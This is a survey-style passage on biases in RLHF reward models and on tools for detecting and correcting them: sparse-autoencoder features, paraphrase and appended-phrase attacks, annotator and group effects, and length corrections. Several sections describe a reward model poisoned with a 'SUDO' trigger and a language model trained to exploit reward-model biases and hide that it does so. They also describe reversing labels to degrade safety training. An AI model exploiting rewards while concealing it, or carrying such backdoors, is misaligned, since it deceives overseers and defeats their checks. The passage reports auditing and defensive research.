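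Other explanations were less complete. Removing the five most important web-address features didn't close the score gap between a response with a link and an irrelevant fact about Paris. Features for film titles and famous names looked influential, but the researchers couldn't confirm this by editing prompts. They also searched only the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score gaps, out of about 155,000, and their test prompts were unlike ordinary assistant replies, so the model may be less crude on normal text. They didn't compare the method with reading high-scoring responses and editing them, which is how developers had already found length bias. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues are mostly critical of sparse autoencoders in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), but they count the experiment among the few cases where the technique has helped with a practical task.

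### Using features to choose which labels to change

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used features to find the preference pairs that teach a reward model about safety. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from three-quarters of the way through the network, using general web text first and then the preference data. For the preference data, they kept only the last token of each sentence, which tends to summarise what came before.

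For each feature, they added up its activations over all the chosen responses (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), and computed

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. A feature with s near 1 is active almost only in chosen responses. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative values for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the top rating. These gave every preference pair a safety score, which is high when the chosen response activates the "safe" features and the rejected one activates the "unsafe" features.

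They then reversed the labels on the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. The table shows accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench after reversing 5% of the labels, with the pairs chosen in different ways.

| How the pairs were chosen | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
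| Largest gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Using features to choose which pairs' labels to reverse lowered safety accuracy the most and did not lower chat accuracy. Reversing only 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered safety accuracy to 83.1% in the smaller model. When GPT-4o-mini chose the pairs by scoring the text directly, reversing 5% of the labels hardly affected safety accuracy (91.9%) but lowered chat accuracy to 76.8%.

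This is good evidence that the features can find influential training pairs, but weaker evidence about how the original reward model computes its score. The features were only used to sort the pairs, and the damage came from training new models on the wrong labels. A simpler sorting method might also have worked, such as looking for pairs where the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies.

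Shi and colleagues also tried to improve the data by dropping the pairs with the lowest safety scores. Dropping 4% raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. Some of that gain may be noise, because dropping different shares of the data at random moved the smaller model's accuracy anywhere from 91.2% to 93.0%, and using 16 or 64 features instead of 32 gave 93.0% and 93.4%. A developer could in principle do the same with features for padding or list formatting, but Shi and colleagues leave open whether the approach works outside safety.

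In their only direct test of cause, which was small, they multiplied the activation of one feature, associated with refusing to cause harm, by five. The scores of the chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. The feature therefore affects the score, though they didn't amplify other features for comparison. The small effect on chat is unsurprising, because multiplying the activation has no effect where the feature is inactive.

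### Building the autoencoder into the reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, got rid of the error term by making the autoencoder part of the reward model, in a design they call SARM. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, threw away its decoder and all the later layers, and attached a reward head directly to the features:

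r = Σ zᵢwᵢ.

They then froze the encoder and trained the head and the earlier layers on the Skywork preference pairs. This design leaves no doubt about whether the score uses a feature. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 points.

The restriction doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. A version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for the larger Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2, an ordinary reward model. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. In a related design, *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) projects a language model's activations onto preference-related directions from a sparse autoencoder, which reduces the number of trained parameters by more than 99%.

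A developer can edit SARM by changing a weight. Zhang and colleagues took the feature most closely associated with safety and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for good responses to safety prompts and barely changed for everything else. Changing a feature's weight can't affect the score of a response in which the feature is inactive, so the test mainly shows that the feature is active on the right responses.

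SARM still learns from raters' choices, so it can still learn their quirks. Ideally, a quirk would appear as a feature with a suspicious label and a large weight. One feature with a positive weight, which GPT-4o labelled "guidance and support", is active on friendly closing lines such as "Take care!" and invitations to ask for more help. If the feature mostly detects sign-offs, SARM is rewarding politeness, although the label suggests it is rewarding useful advice.

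### Features that change under paraphrase

A reward model that judged quality would rank two responses the same way after a change of wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests this with three methods that try to reverse preferences a reward model originally got right. The first uses the gradient of the score to find the tokens that affect it most, then has GPT-4o paraphrase them without changing the meaning, repeating up to 15 times until the preference flips. The second appends a warning to the better response, for example that it "may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse one. The third applies only to a model deliberately poisoned to reverse its preferences when the prompt contains the word SUDO.

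On the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, paraphrasing reversed 41% of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's correct preferences, and the appended phrases reversed 36%. The paraphrases come from a deliberate search for weak points, so ordinary rewording would presumably reverse fewer. The appended phrases may also change quality, though the study assumes they don't, because a good answer is arguably worse with a statement at the end that it is dangerous.

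The study then trained a classifier on layer 12 activations to distinguish the altered pairs from the originals. For paraphrases, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time with autoencoder features and 50.9% with raw hidden states, which is close to guessing. But the altered pairs were compared only with untouched text, not with paraphrases that left the preference unchanged, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's editing. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, accuracy fell to 72.5%.

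The study also tried two ways of restoring the original preferences. One suppresses the 200 features whose activations rise most in altered text. The other leaves the reward model unchanged and adds to its score a learned correction computed from all the features. The table gives the percentage of reversed preferences that each method restored in the poisoned model, along with two controls.

| Method | Paraphrase | Appended phrases | Trigger word |
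|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress 200 selected features | 35.4 | 50.4 | 95.1 |
| Suppress 200 random features | 34.8 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
| Learned correction from features | 26.6 | 92.0 | 21.3 |
| Learned correction from raw hidden states | 18.6 | 74.9 | 14.0 |

The selected features clearly matter for the trigger word. For paraphrase, suppressing random features worked equally well, so there is no evidence that the method found the features responsible. One likely reason is that suppression replaces the hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which may flip some close preferences back on its own.

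Replacing the hidden state could also explain the side effects. Suppressing features lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy from 87% to about 81% for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 83% to about 60% for its smaller Qwen model. The learned correction left both accuracies almost unchanged. In the Llama model, it restored 81% of the preferences reversed by appended phrases, and 69% when the test phrases used a different vocabulary, but only 21% of those reversed by paraphrase. The method therefore works best against a recognisable cue. The qualities that rater quirks favour, such as polish or a confident tone, are spread across a whole response, which makes them more like paraphrase.

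### How to tell whether a label is right

An autoencoder produces numbered features without names. Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most and asking a language model what they have in common. The name can be wrong even when the feature tracks something real. In an ordinary language model, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian subjects almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

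A more serious example is feature 11702 in *SAFER*, which the paper labels "harmful or unsafe content" and lists among the features of bad responses. But the longer explanations by GPT-4o and by a person both describe text about avoiding harm. In one example, the rejected response refuses to give tips for a backstab in the video game Dark Souls. The feature probably responds to cautious language and is listed as negative because raters disliked needless refusals. A developer who relied on the short label would conclude that the data penalizes harmful content, when in this case it probably penalizes needless caution.

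Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's on 500 random features, and more than 80% matched exactly. But the scale measures only how relevant a feature is to safety. Features for unsafe content and features for refusals both get the top rating, so two judges can give a feature the same rating and still disagree about what it detects.

Labels can also make features seem more distinct than they are. In SARM, the same sentence about reusable code appears among the examples for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training does not guarantee features that match human concepts. BiasReducer, covered in a later section, partly avoids this problem by using a supervised sparse encoder.

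The passages that activate a feature most can't show what it misses. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations the AUC was 0.64, and the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A "flattery" feature in a reward model could also miss flattery in another language or style, and suppressing the feature would then leave part of the bias in place.

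A better way to test a feature's label is to predict something new from it. If a feature detects lists, it should activate when a researcher rewrites prose as a list and switch off when they rewrite a list as prose. It should not activate on a long, well-organised answer without a list. The researcher can then suppress the feature and check whether the reward model's bonus for lists shrinks on these rewrites. The 2024 experiment on thanks and apologies came closest to this, using a handful of questions.

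### Auditors looking for a known list of biases

To test whether features help people find a problem, researchers can create the problem themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a language model that exploits reward-model biases. Their auditors examined this policy and had no biased reward model to inspect, because the biases were fictional and the training reward was simulated.

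Marks and colleagues invented 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes even where it doesn't belong. They continued training a language model on documents that described these biases as real research findings. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it had read that reward models score highly.

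Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this.

| Team | Access | Result | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Found the biases through an autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Found them through features and prompting | 31 |
| 3 | Training data, no autoencoders | Found them through prompting and keyword search | 10 |
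| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Didn't find them | 70 or more |

The researcher who succeeded fastest gave the model a sentence saying that the assistant was an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. One of these features responded to documents about reward-model biases. Marks and colleagues later found that a semantic search using the same sentence would have turned up the same documents, but that features worked better than semantic search for some other prompts.

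The feature was easy to interpret because the training data contained documents that explicitly described the biases. Only 0.01% of the sequences the auditors received were such documents, but one was enough to reveal the biases. A real reward model learns to favor lists by training on thousands of choices, none of which mentions lists, so the passages that activate a feature would be much harder to interpret. The results also can't be used to rank the methods, since the teams differed in size and experience. The comparison between teams 1 to 3 and team 4 mostly reflects access to the training data.

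*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a version of the model, so outside researchers can now run similar tests. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours such as sycophancy, and gave an automated auditor different sets of tools to examine them. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the auditor did best with tools that only query the models from outside.

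### Comparison with simple probes

If a sparse autoencoder recovers the concepts a network uses, its features should make those concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, a language model. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five standard kinds of probe. They then added probes built on autoencoder features to the candidates and checked whether choosing from the larger set improved performance on the test data.

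With plenty of data, the autoencoder probes were selected for 14 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. They gave no overall advantage when the researchers reduced the training data, made one class rare or corrupted some of the labels. In eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text, such as by being in another language, they often did worse than logistic regression.

Autoencoder features revealed flaws in the datasets. In a task of distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's, a feature that responded mostly to punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. A reward model might learn this kind of shortcut. But logistic regression revealed the same shortcut when the researchers looked at which tokens it responded to most.

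The near-perfect detection of altered responses in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* may not fully answer this criticism. The study did add fairer baselines, including a linear probe and a probe on principal components, and neither came close to the autoencoder features. But it averages activations over every token in the response. Averaging raw hidden states can obscure a signal that appears at only a few tokens, while an autoencoder picks out the signal at each token before the averaging. In earlier work by Kantamneni and colleagues, taking each feature's maximum over all the tokens raised the autoencoder probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the rate fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could learn how to weight the tokens. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* doesn't include a probe that learns this weighting.

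Kantamneni and colleagues report one result that is more encouraging for work on rater quirks. About a quarter of the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were wrong, judging by the majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, a single autoencoder feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, although the two did about equally well overall. Logistic regression had learned from the wrong labels, whereas the autoencoder had learned its features without using labels. A probe trained on raters' choices will learn their quirks in the same way. The researchers did use the labels to choose the feature, and they found this in only one dataset, but the result suggests that autoencoders may be most useful where the labels are biased.

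## Preferences of particular annotators and groups

Researchers can test a reward model for length bias by making a response longer, but no edit to a response can show whether the model has learned the tastes of particular raters, because those tastes belong to the people who made the labels. Researchers could instead compare different raters' labels, but most datasets don't record who labelled what. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that rater IDs are not reliably available and that details such as workload and breaks are usually missing too. Even when a dataset has rater IDs, an ordinary reward model doesn't receive them, so it has to give a single score to a response that some raters like and others dislike.

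### What a single score does with disagreement

If 50 raters always prefer lists, another 50 always prefer paragraphs, and all of them label the same number of pairs, lists win half the time and a Bradley–Terry model gives the two formats equal scores. If the raters who prefer lists each label three times as many pairs as the others, lists win 75% of the comparisons and score 1.10 points higher, although no rater's preference has changed. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy then writes a list about 59,000 times as often as prose that was equally likely under the reference policy, so half the raters almost never get the format they prefer.

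Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't receive, including the rater's identity. They prove that with unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of responses, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. The Borda count of a response a is

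BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ p(a, b),

where the sum runs over all responses b in the set A, and p(a, b) is the probability that a rater prefers a to b. The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each response matches the number in the data, apart from a small penalty that keeps the scores finite. Raising a response's score raises its predicted wins, so the responses with more wins must have higher scores.

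Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Borda count then picks B, although 60% of raters prefer A to B.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B gets the highest score because it always beats C, even though most raters prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would come first. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developer collected. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this way of scoring also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

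Comparisons also leave out how much each rater cares about the choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose makers ask customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of the customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10 units, mentioning the grant adds 1.2 units on average. But mentioning it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39 points lower than leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

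They suggest having the reward model output a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the network gives a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Responses that divide the raters should get a wide distribution. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where raters judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The share of the variation in scores that the text accounted for was 0.89 with only the helpfulness labels and 0.77 with only the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 with both. The method had detected that the combined labels followed two different standards.

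Using the distributions also reduced how often the model preferred harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of the jailbreaks tested. Scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution reduced this to 20.3% in the version above and 13.4% in another. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by about 2 points.

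A wide distribution doesn't show who disagrees or which side is right, though. Scoring responses by the low end of the distribution penalises any response that some raters strongly dislike. It would probably penalise mentioning the Pell Grant as well.

### Testing how reward models treat groups

Without records of the raters, most researchers have tested how reward models treat social groups. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score every answer option for questions from US opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores for each question into percentages, as if the reward model were a population of respondents, and measured how close these were to the answers of 60 demographic groups. The overall level of agreement depended mainly on the reward model, but the ranking of the groups was more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. Agreement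 was highest with people from the American South with less formal education.

Part of that consistency may come from the conversion to percentages. Reward scores have no natural scale, and a model that scores all the options about equally will produce nearly equal percentages. Those percentages will resemble the answers of any group whose members disagree among themselves, whatever the group believes. Ranking the groups by how evenly their answers are spread would show how much of the 0.67 this explains. Elle also tried telling the reward models which group to answer for, in three ways, which had little effect and reduced agreement more often than it improved it. Most of the data come from 2024, so newer models may respond differently.

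In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used fixed rules to translate the prompts and responses in 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench. Accuracy fell for every model, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. On a question about where to euthanize a sick dog, one model scored a sympathetic answer above a refusal in the original English, but below it after translation.

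All 17 models also scored the translated responses lower than the originals, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. But the translations may sound unnatural, since speakers of the dialect gave some of the rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness in an earlier evaluation. Mire and colleagues therefore also used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets and their translations into mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no significant difference. This check is also imperfect, because the texts had no prompts and were unlike chatbot answers. The drop in accuracy is probably more important, because it suggests that reward models judge answers less well for people who write in this dialect.

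In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) compared two copies of the same answer, one beginning "I am a woman." and the other "I am a man." Unlike most reward models, theirs read both answers together. A model trained on a Reddit forum for legal advice preferred the "woman" version 90% of the time. It also preferred "I am black." to "I am white." 79% of the time. However, it preferred an answer with either gender statement to one with no statement in more than 90% of comparisons, so it may have been rewarding any personal introduction.

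These statements sometimes mattered more than the quality of the answer. The model normally agreed with the forum's votes 79% of the time. Putting "I am a man." before the better answer and "I am a woman." before the worse one lowered that by 9 points, and switching the statements raised it by 6. Kumar and colleagues found such biases in seven base models and concluded that the biases come from the preference data, but the base models could also share a bias from pretraining.

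The newest of these tests keeps the response fixed and changes the prompt. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender of the person described, where this shouldn't affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. They then used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model to score each response under both prompts, using only responses that contained no words for race or gender. The same response scored 0.243 points higher on average with "white" in the prompt instead of "black", and 0.236 higher with "male" instead of "female".

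These averages might not affect training, because most reinforcement learning methods for language models compare only responses to the same prompt. A bonus that every response to the white prompt receives cancels out. To find the part that doesn't cancel, Demir and colleagues split the responses by the prompt they were originally written for.

| Written for | Extra score under the white or male prompt |
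|---|---|
| White prompt | +0.331 |
| Black prompt | +0.153 |
| Male prompt | +0.379 |
| Female prompt | +0.088 |

The two figures for race differ, as do the two for gender, so the reward model does more than add a constant. It scores responses higher under the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. A policy trained on this score can get a higher reward by answering men and women differently, even on questions where gender is irrelevant.

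Together, these studies do not show that reward models in general favour a particular group. The model from the legal advice forum preferred answers by women and black people, while the Skywork model gave higher scores to prompts about men and white people. The tests used different models, and the first put the identity in the response while the second put it in the prompt.

### The person in the text and the person who labelled it

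These four studies show how reward models score text by or about a group, or how closely their scores match the group's opinions. None of them shows that particular annotators influenced the reward model. The preference for "I am a woman." could have come from female voters, male voters or the base model. Christian and colleagues found that a base model's values can persist through preference training.

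Showing that a reward model has picked up its annotators' preferences would take a different experiment. A researcher could train two reward models from the same base model and on the same preference pairs, one with labels from younger raters and the other with labels from older raters. These models would have to differ more than two models trained on labels from random groups of the same size. Even then, age might not be the cause. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict how individual annotators would label a text. Information about age, gender, race and education helped a lot when nobody else shared an annotator's combination of attributes, but very little when many others did. The models were using the attributes to identify individuals and had learned almost nothing about the groups. In a small dataset, an apparent preference of older women could be the preference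 of one older woman who labelled many pairs.

A rater's choices may also change over time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful or distressing work could change what raters reward, for instance by making them favour emotionally intense validation. Suppose rested raters choose the more validating response half the time and strained raters choose it 70% of the time. If strained raters make half of the labels, validation wins 60% of comparisons and gains 0.41 points. Collecting more labels under the same working conditions wouldn't help. A majority vote wouldn't either, because the strained raters all lean the same way.

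Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose five predictions, with thresholds for an initial audit, and a plan for a pilot study on public models, but they report no data. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with less from people who compare chatbot answers.

### Reward models with a variable for each rater

Some researchers give the reward model information about the rater. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add an encoder that maps a few of a rater's past choices to a vector z. The reward for response y to prompt x becomes r(x, y, z), so the same response can score differently for different raters. Their method trains the network to predict the rater's other choices, and penalises it for moving the distribution of z away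 from a standard normal.

They tested this on simulated raters. One type always chose the response that GPT-4 had rated more helpful, and the other always chose the more honest one. They removed pairs on which the two types agreed, so a single score couldn't do better than chance. The ordinary reward model, built on GPT-2, was right 50% of the time. The model with z was right 75% of the time, and its values of z formed two clusters that matched the two types. With four types of rater, adding z raised accuracy from 53% to 61%.

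In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the network often learns to ignore z. They check for this by reversing all of a rater's choices. If the encoder works, z should move to the opposite side of zero. If z hardly moves, it carries no information about the rater. Their method trains the encoder to produce this mirror image and makes two other changes. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on simulated raters. A dimension of z counts as active if it varies noticeably between raters.

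| Method | Accuracy, two types | Active dimensions | Accuracy, four types | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 62.6% | | 57.4% | |
| Poddar and colleagues' method | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Kim and Kim's method | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

With four types, the older method had reverted to a single score. The result for two types is more surprising, because 91% of the dimensions were active but accuracy was no better than with a single score. A variable can differ between raters without helping to predict their choices, much as a probe can find information that the reward head doesn't use. *VISTA* (2026), which infers a person's values from a few survey answers, borrows the mirror-image training and guards against this problem by comparing results using each person's own variable with results using shuffled ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization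 via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also represents each user as a distribution, so that the model can account for uncertainty about them.

Simulated raters follow simple rules, and real people are much harder to tell apart. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) studied real raters from PRISM and Community Alignment, which both record who made each choice. They froze the Skywork reward model that Nadaf had studied and fitted new scores to its final hidden state h:

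r_u = h·V(w̄ + δ_u).

The columns of V are directions that all the raters share, w̄ is the population's weighting of them, and δ_u is how far rater u's weighting departs from w̄. Setting every δ_u to zero shows how much these individual differences contribute.

On Community Alignment, the shared part predicted choices about 3 percentage points better than Skywork's own reward head, but the individual part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The individual part had no measurable benefit even when the analysis was limited to people with at least 200 labelled pairs. For people the model hadn't seen before, fitting δ_u to five pairs made predictions 1.2 points worse.

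The method can find individual preferences if they are strong enough. On synthetic raters with conflicting tastes, one shared direction was right 52% of the time, while each rater's own direction was right 91% of the time. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge that the method could have missed weaker preferences or ones that the network encodes differently. Movva and colleagues found a small gain on Community Alignment by fitting each rater's taste for lists, so individual differences probably exist but are easier to detect one named feature at a time.

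Eldagla and colleagues also found a formatting error in the published code for LoRe, an earlier method they compared with their own. The code stored the preferred response as plain text and the rejected response as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response by its lack of brackets. Fixing this lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the original reward model.

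Even with a reliable direction for a rater, it would be hard to tell which preference it represents. The usual approach is to compare it with concept directions like the ones Nadaf used, which are computed from contrasting texts. But when Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write these texts from identical instructions, the two versions of each concept direction had an average cosine of only 0.67. For repetition the cosine was −0.25, so the same rater could seem to like repetition according to one set of texts and dislike it according to the other.

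No published study appears to have decoded annotators' identities from an ordinary reward model. It isn't obvious what success would mean, since the hidden state for a given prompt and response is the same whoever labelled the pair. A probe could still appear to succeed if raters had written their own prompts, because it could identify them by topic or style. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that probes could identify a user's demographic group from language models' activations with 100% accuracy when users introduced themselves, but this is information about the person in the text. A convincing study of annotators would have several people label the same pairs, so that a probe couldn't identify them from the text.

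### When a difference between raters is not a quirk

Some differences between annotators reflect legitimate values, and a reward model that ignored them would be worse. For example, a low-income student may want to know about the Pell Grant while a high-income student finds it irrelevant, and neither is mistaken. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review research that treats disagreement between annotators as information, including evidence that, on subjective tasks, models that preserve individual annotators' views can outperform models trained on majority votes.

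One way to separate values from quirks is to ask whether the rater would stand by the choice after learning what caused it. A rater who chose a wrong answer because it sounded confident would probably want to change their choice, and so might one who was exhausted at the time. A rater who prefers paragraphs to lists probably wouldn't. That preference is a good guide to how a chatbot should answer that rater, but it becomes a quirk if a single score applies it to everyone else.

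The test has limits, because some people would knowingly choose flattery, and a personalised reward model would learn to flatter them. Developers who regard that as sycophancy have to overrule the rater and apply their own values. Giving more weight to people who care strongly would help the student who needs the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could also be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. Research on dialect shows why developers shouldn't guess what a group wants. All 17 reward models in Mire and colleagues' study scored mainstream English replies higher, even when the prompt was in African American Language. But Mire and colleagues also cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English, so correcting the apparent bias might not give them what they want.

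## Correcting the score or retraining the model

Developers can correct for a quirk without knowing where the reward model represents it. They can estimate how much the quirk adds to each score and subtract that amount, or retrain the model so that its score depends less on the quirk. Bharadwaj and colleagues did the latter by adding training pairs that counter the quirk. Most of these methods need few resources, so editing the network's internals is only worthwhile if it works better.

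Many methods for reducing length bias aim for a score that doesn't correlate with length. Fein and colleagues instead aim for a score that doesn't depend on length among equally correct answers, and that never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one just because it is more verbose. A score can meet this target and still correlate with length if longer answers are correct more often.

### Subtracting the effect of length

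The simplest correction takes a fixed amount off the score for each character:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − α|y|,

where |y| is the number of characters in the response and α is often 0.001. An extra 1,000 characters then costs one point, which means very different things in different models. One point is a modest handicap in Skywork, where the scores in a pair can differ by several points, but it would swamp everything else in ArmoRM, whose scores in the *RATE* examples were mostly below 0.2.

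Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the correction from the model's own scores. They assume that each score is the sum of an underlying reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias at a given length, they take the scored responses closest to that length, fit a straight line to their scores with the most weight on the nearest ones, and read off the line's value. This is locally weighted regression. They repeat the fit several times, giving less weight to outliers. If the result is r̂(|y|), the corrected score is

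r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − r̂(|y|).

The method needs no preference labels and no training, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one CPU.

Huang and colleagues tested score correction on 33 reward models using RewardBench. The average absolute correlation between score and length was 0.293. The fixed penalty lowered it to 0.209, and the regression lowered it to 0.023. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.11 points with a version that applied the fixed penalty before the regression. In principle the penalty should make no difference there, because a local straight-line fit removes it, so any difference between the versions with and without it presumably comes from other settings. Policies trained on pairs chosen with regression-corrected scores had length-adjusted win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than policies trained on pairs chosen with the original scores.

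The rise in accuracy suggests that, on these test pairs, the correction removed more bias than legitimate credit. But the regression can't separate the two, because it assumes that responses of any two lengths deserve the same reward on average. That assumption is false if longer answers are more often complete. The invented reward model that rewards completeness and ignores length gives long answers higher scores on average only because more of them are complete, but the regression treats the whole difference as bias.

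| Response | Original score | Average for its length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, complete | 3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Short, complete | 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Long, incomplete | 1 | 2.6 | −1.6 |
| Short, incomplete | 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 |

The original model gave the same score to a long complete answer and a short complete one, but the corrected score is 1 point higher for the short one. The correction also reduces the lead of a long complete answer over a short incomplete one from 2 points to 1. Huang and colleagues found that their method reverses few preferences in models with little length bias. However, they measured bias by the correlation between score and length, so they would have counted this model as biased.

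The same procedure works for any feature a program can count. It raised accuracy by 1.86 points on average when applied to headings, lists and bold type. It carries the same risk of removing credit when a list improves an answer.

### Training a separate score for length

*ODIN* (Chen et al., 2024) separates length from quality during training. Its reward model has two linear heads, and both learn to predict the raters' choices. An extra loss term pushes one head's output to correlate with length and the other's not to. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head.

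The quality head is trained only to predict raters' choices without its output correlating with length, so despite its name, it can still reward lists or a confident tone. If complete answers tend to be longer, it also has to reward completeness less.

The correlation that *ODIN* penalises captures only straight-line relationships. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, let the relationship bend. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts by training an ordinary reward model. A small second network then learns to predict the score r from the length alone, which gives a curve r̂. In the last stage, the reward model trains on

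loss = L_BT + |ρ(r, r̂)|,

where L_BT is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and ρ is the correlation within a batch. The two networks take turns, eight steps each, so that the curve keeps up with the changing score.

Zhao and colleagues trained on 30,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and dipped slightly in places. A fixed penalty per token would therefore correct too little among short answers and too much among long ones. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each reward model agreed with the raters, split by whether the raters preferred the longer or the shorter response.

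| Method | Qwen, longer preferred | Qwen, shorter preferred | Gemma, longer preferred | Gemma, shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.7 | 56.9 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Fixed penalty | 79.8 | 59.0 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| ODIN | 78.6 | 59.5 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6 | 65.7 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

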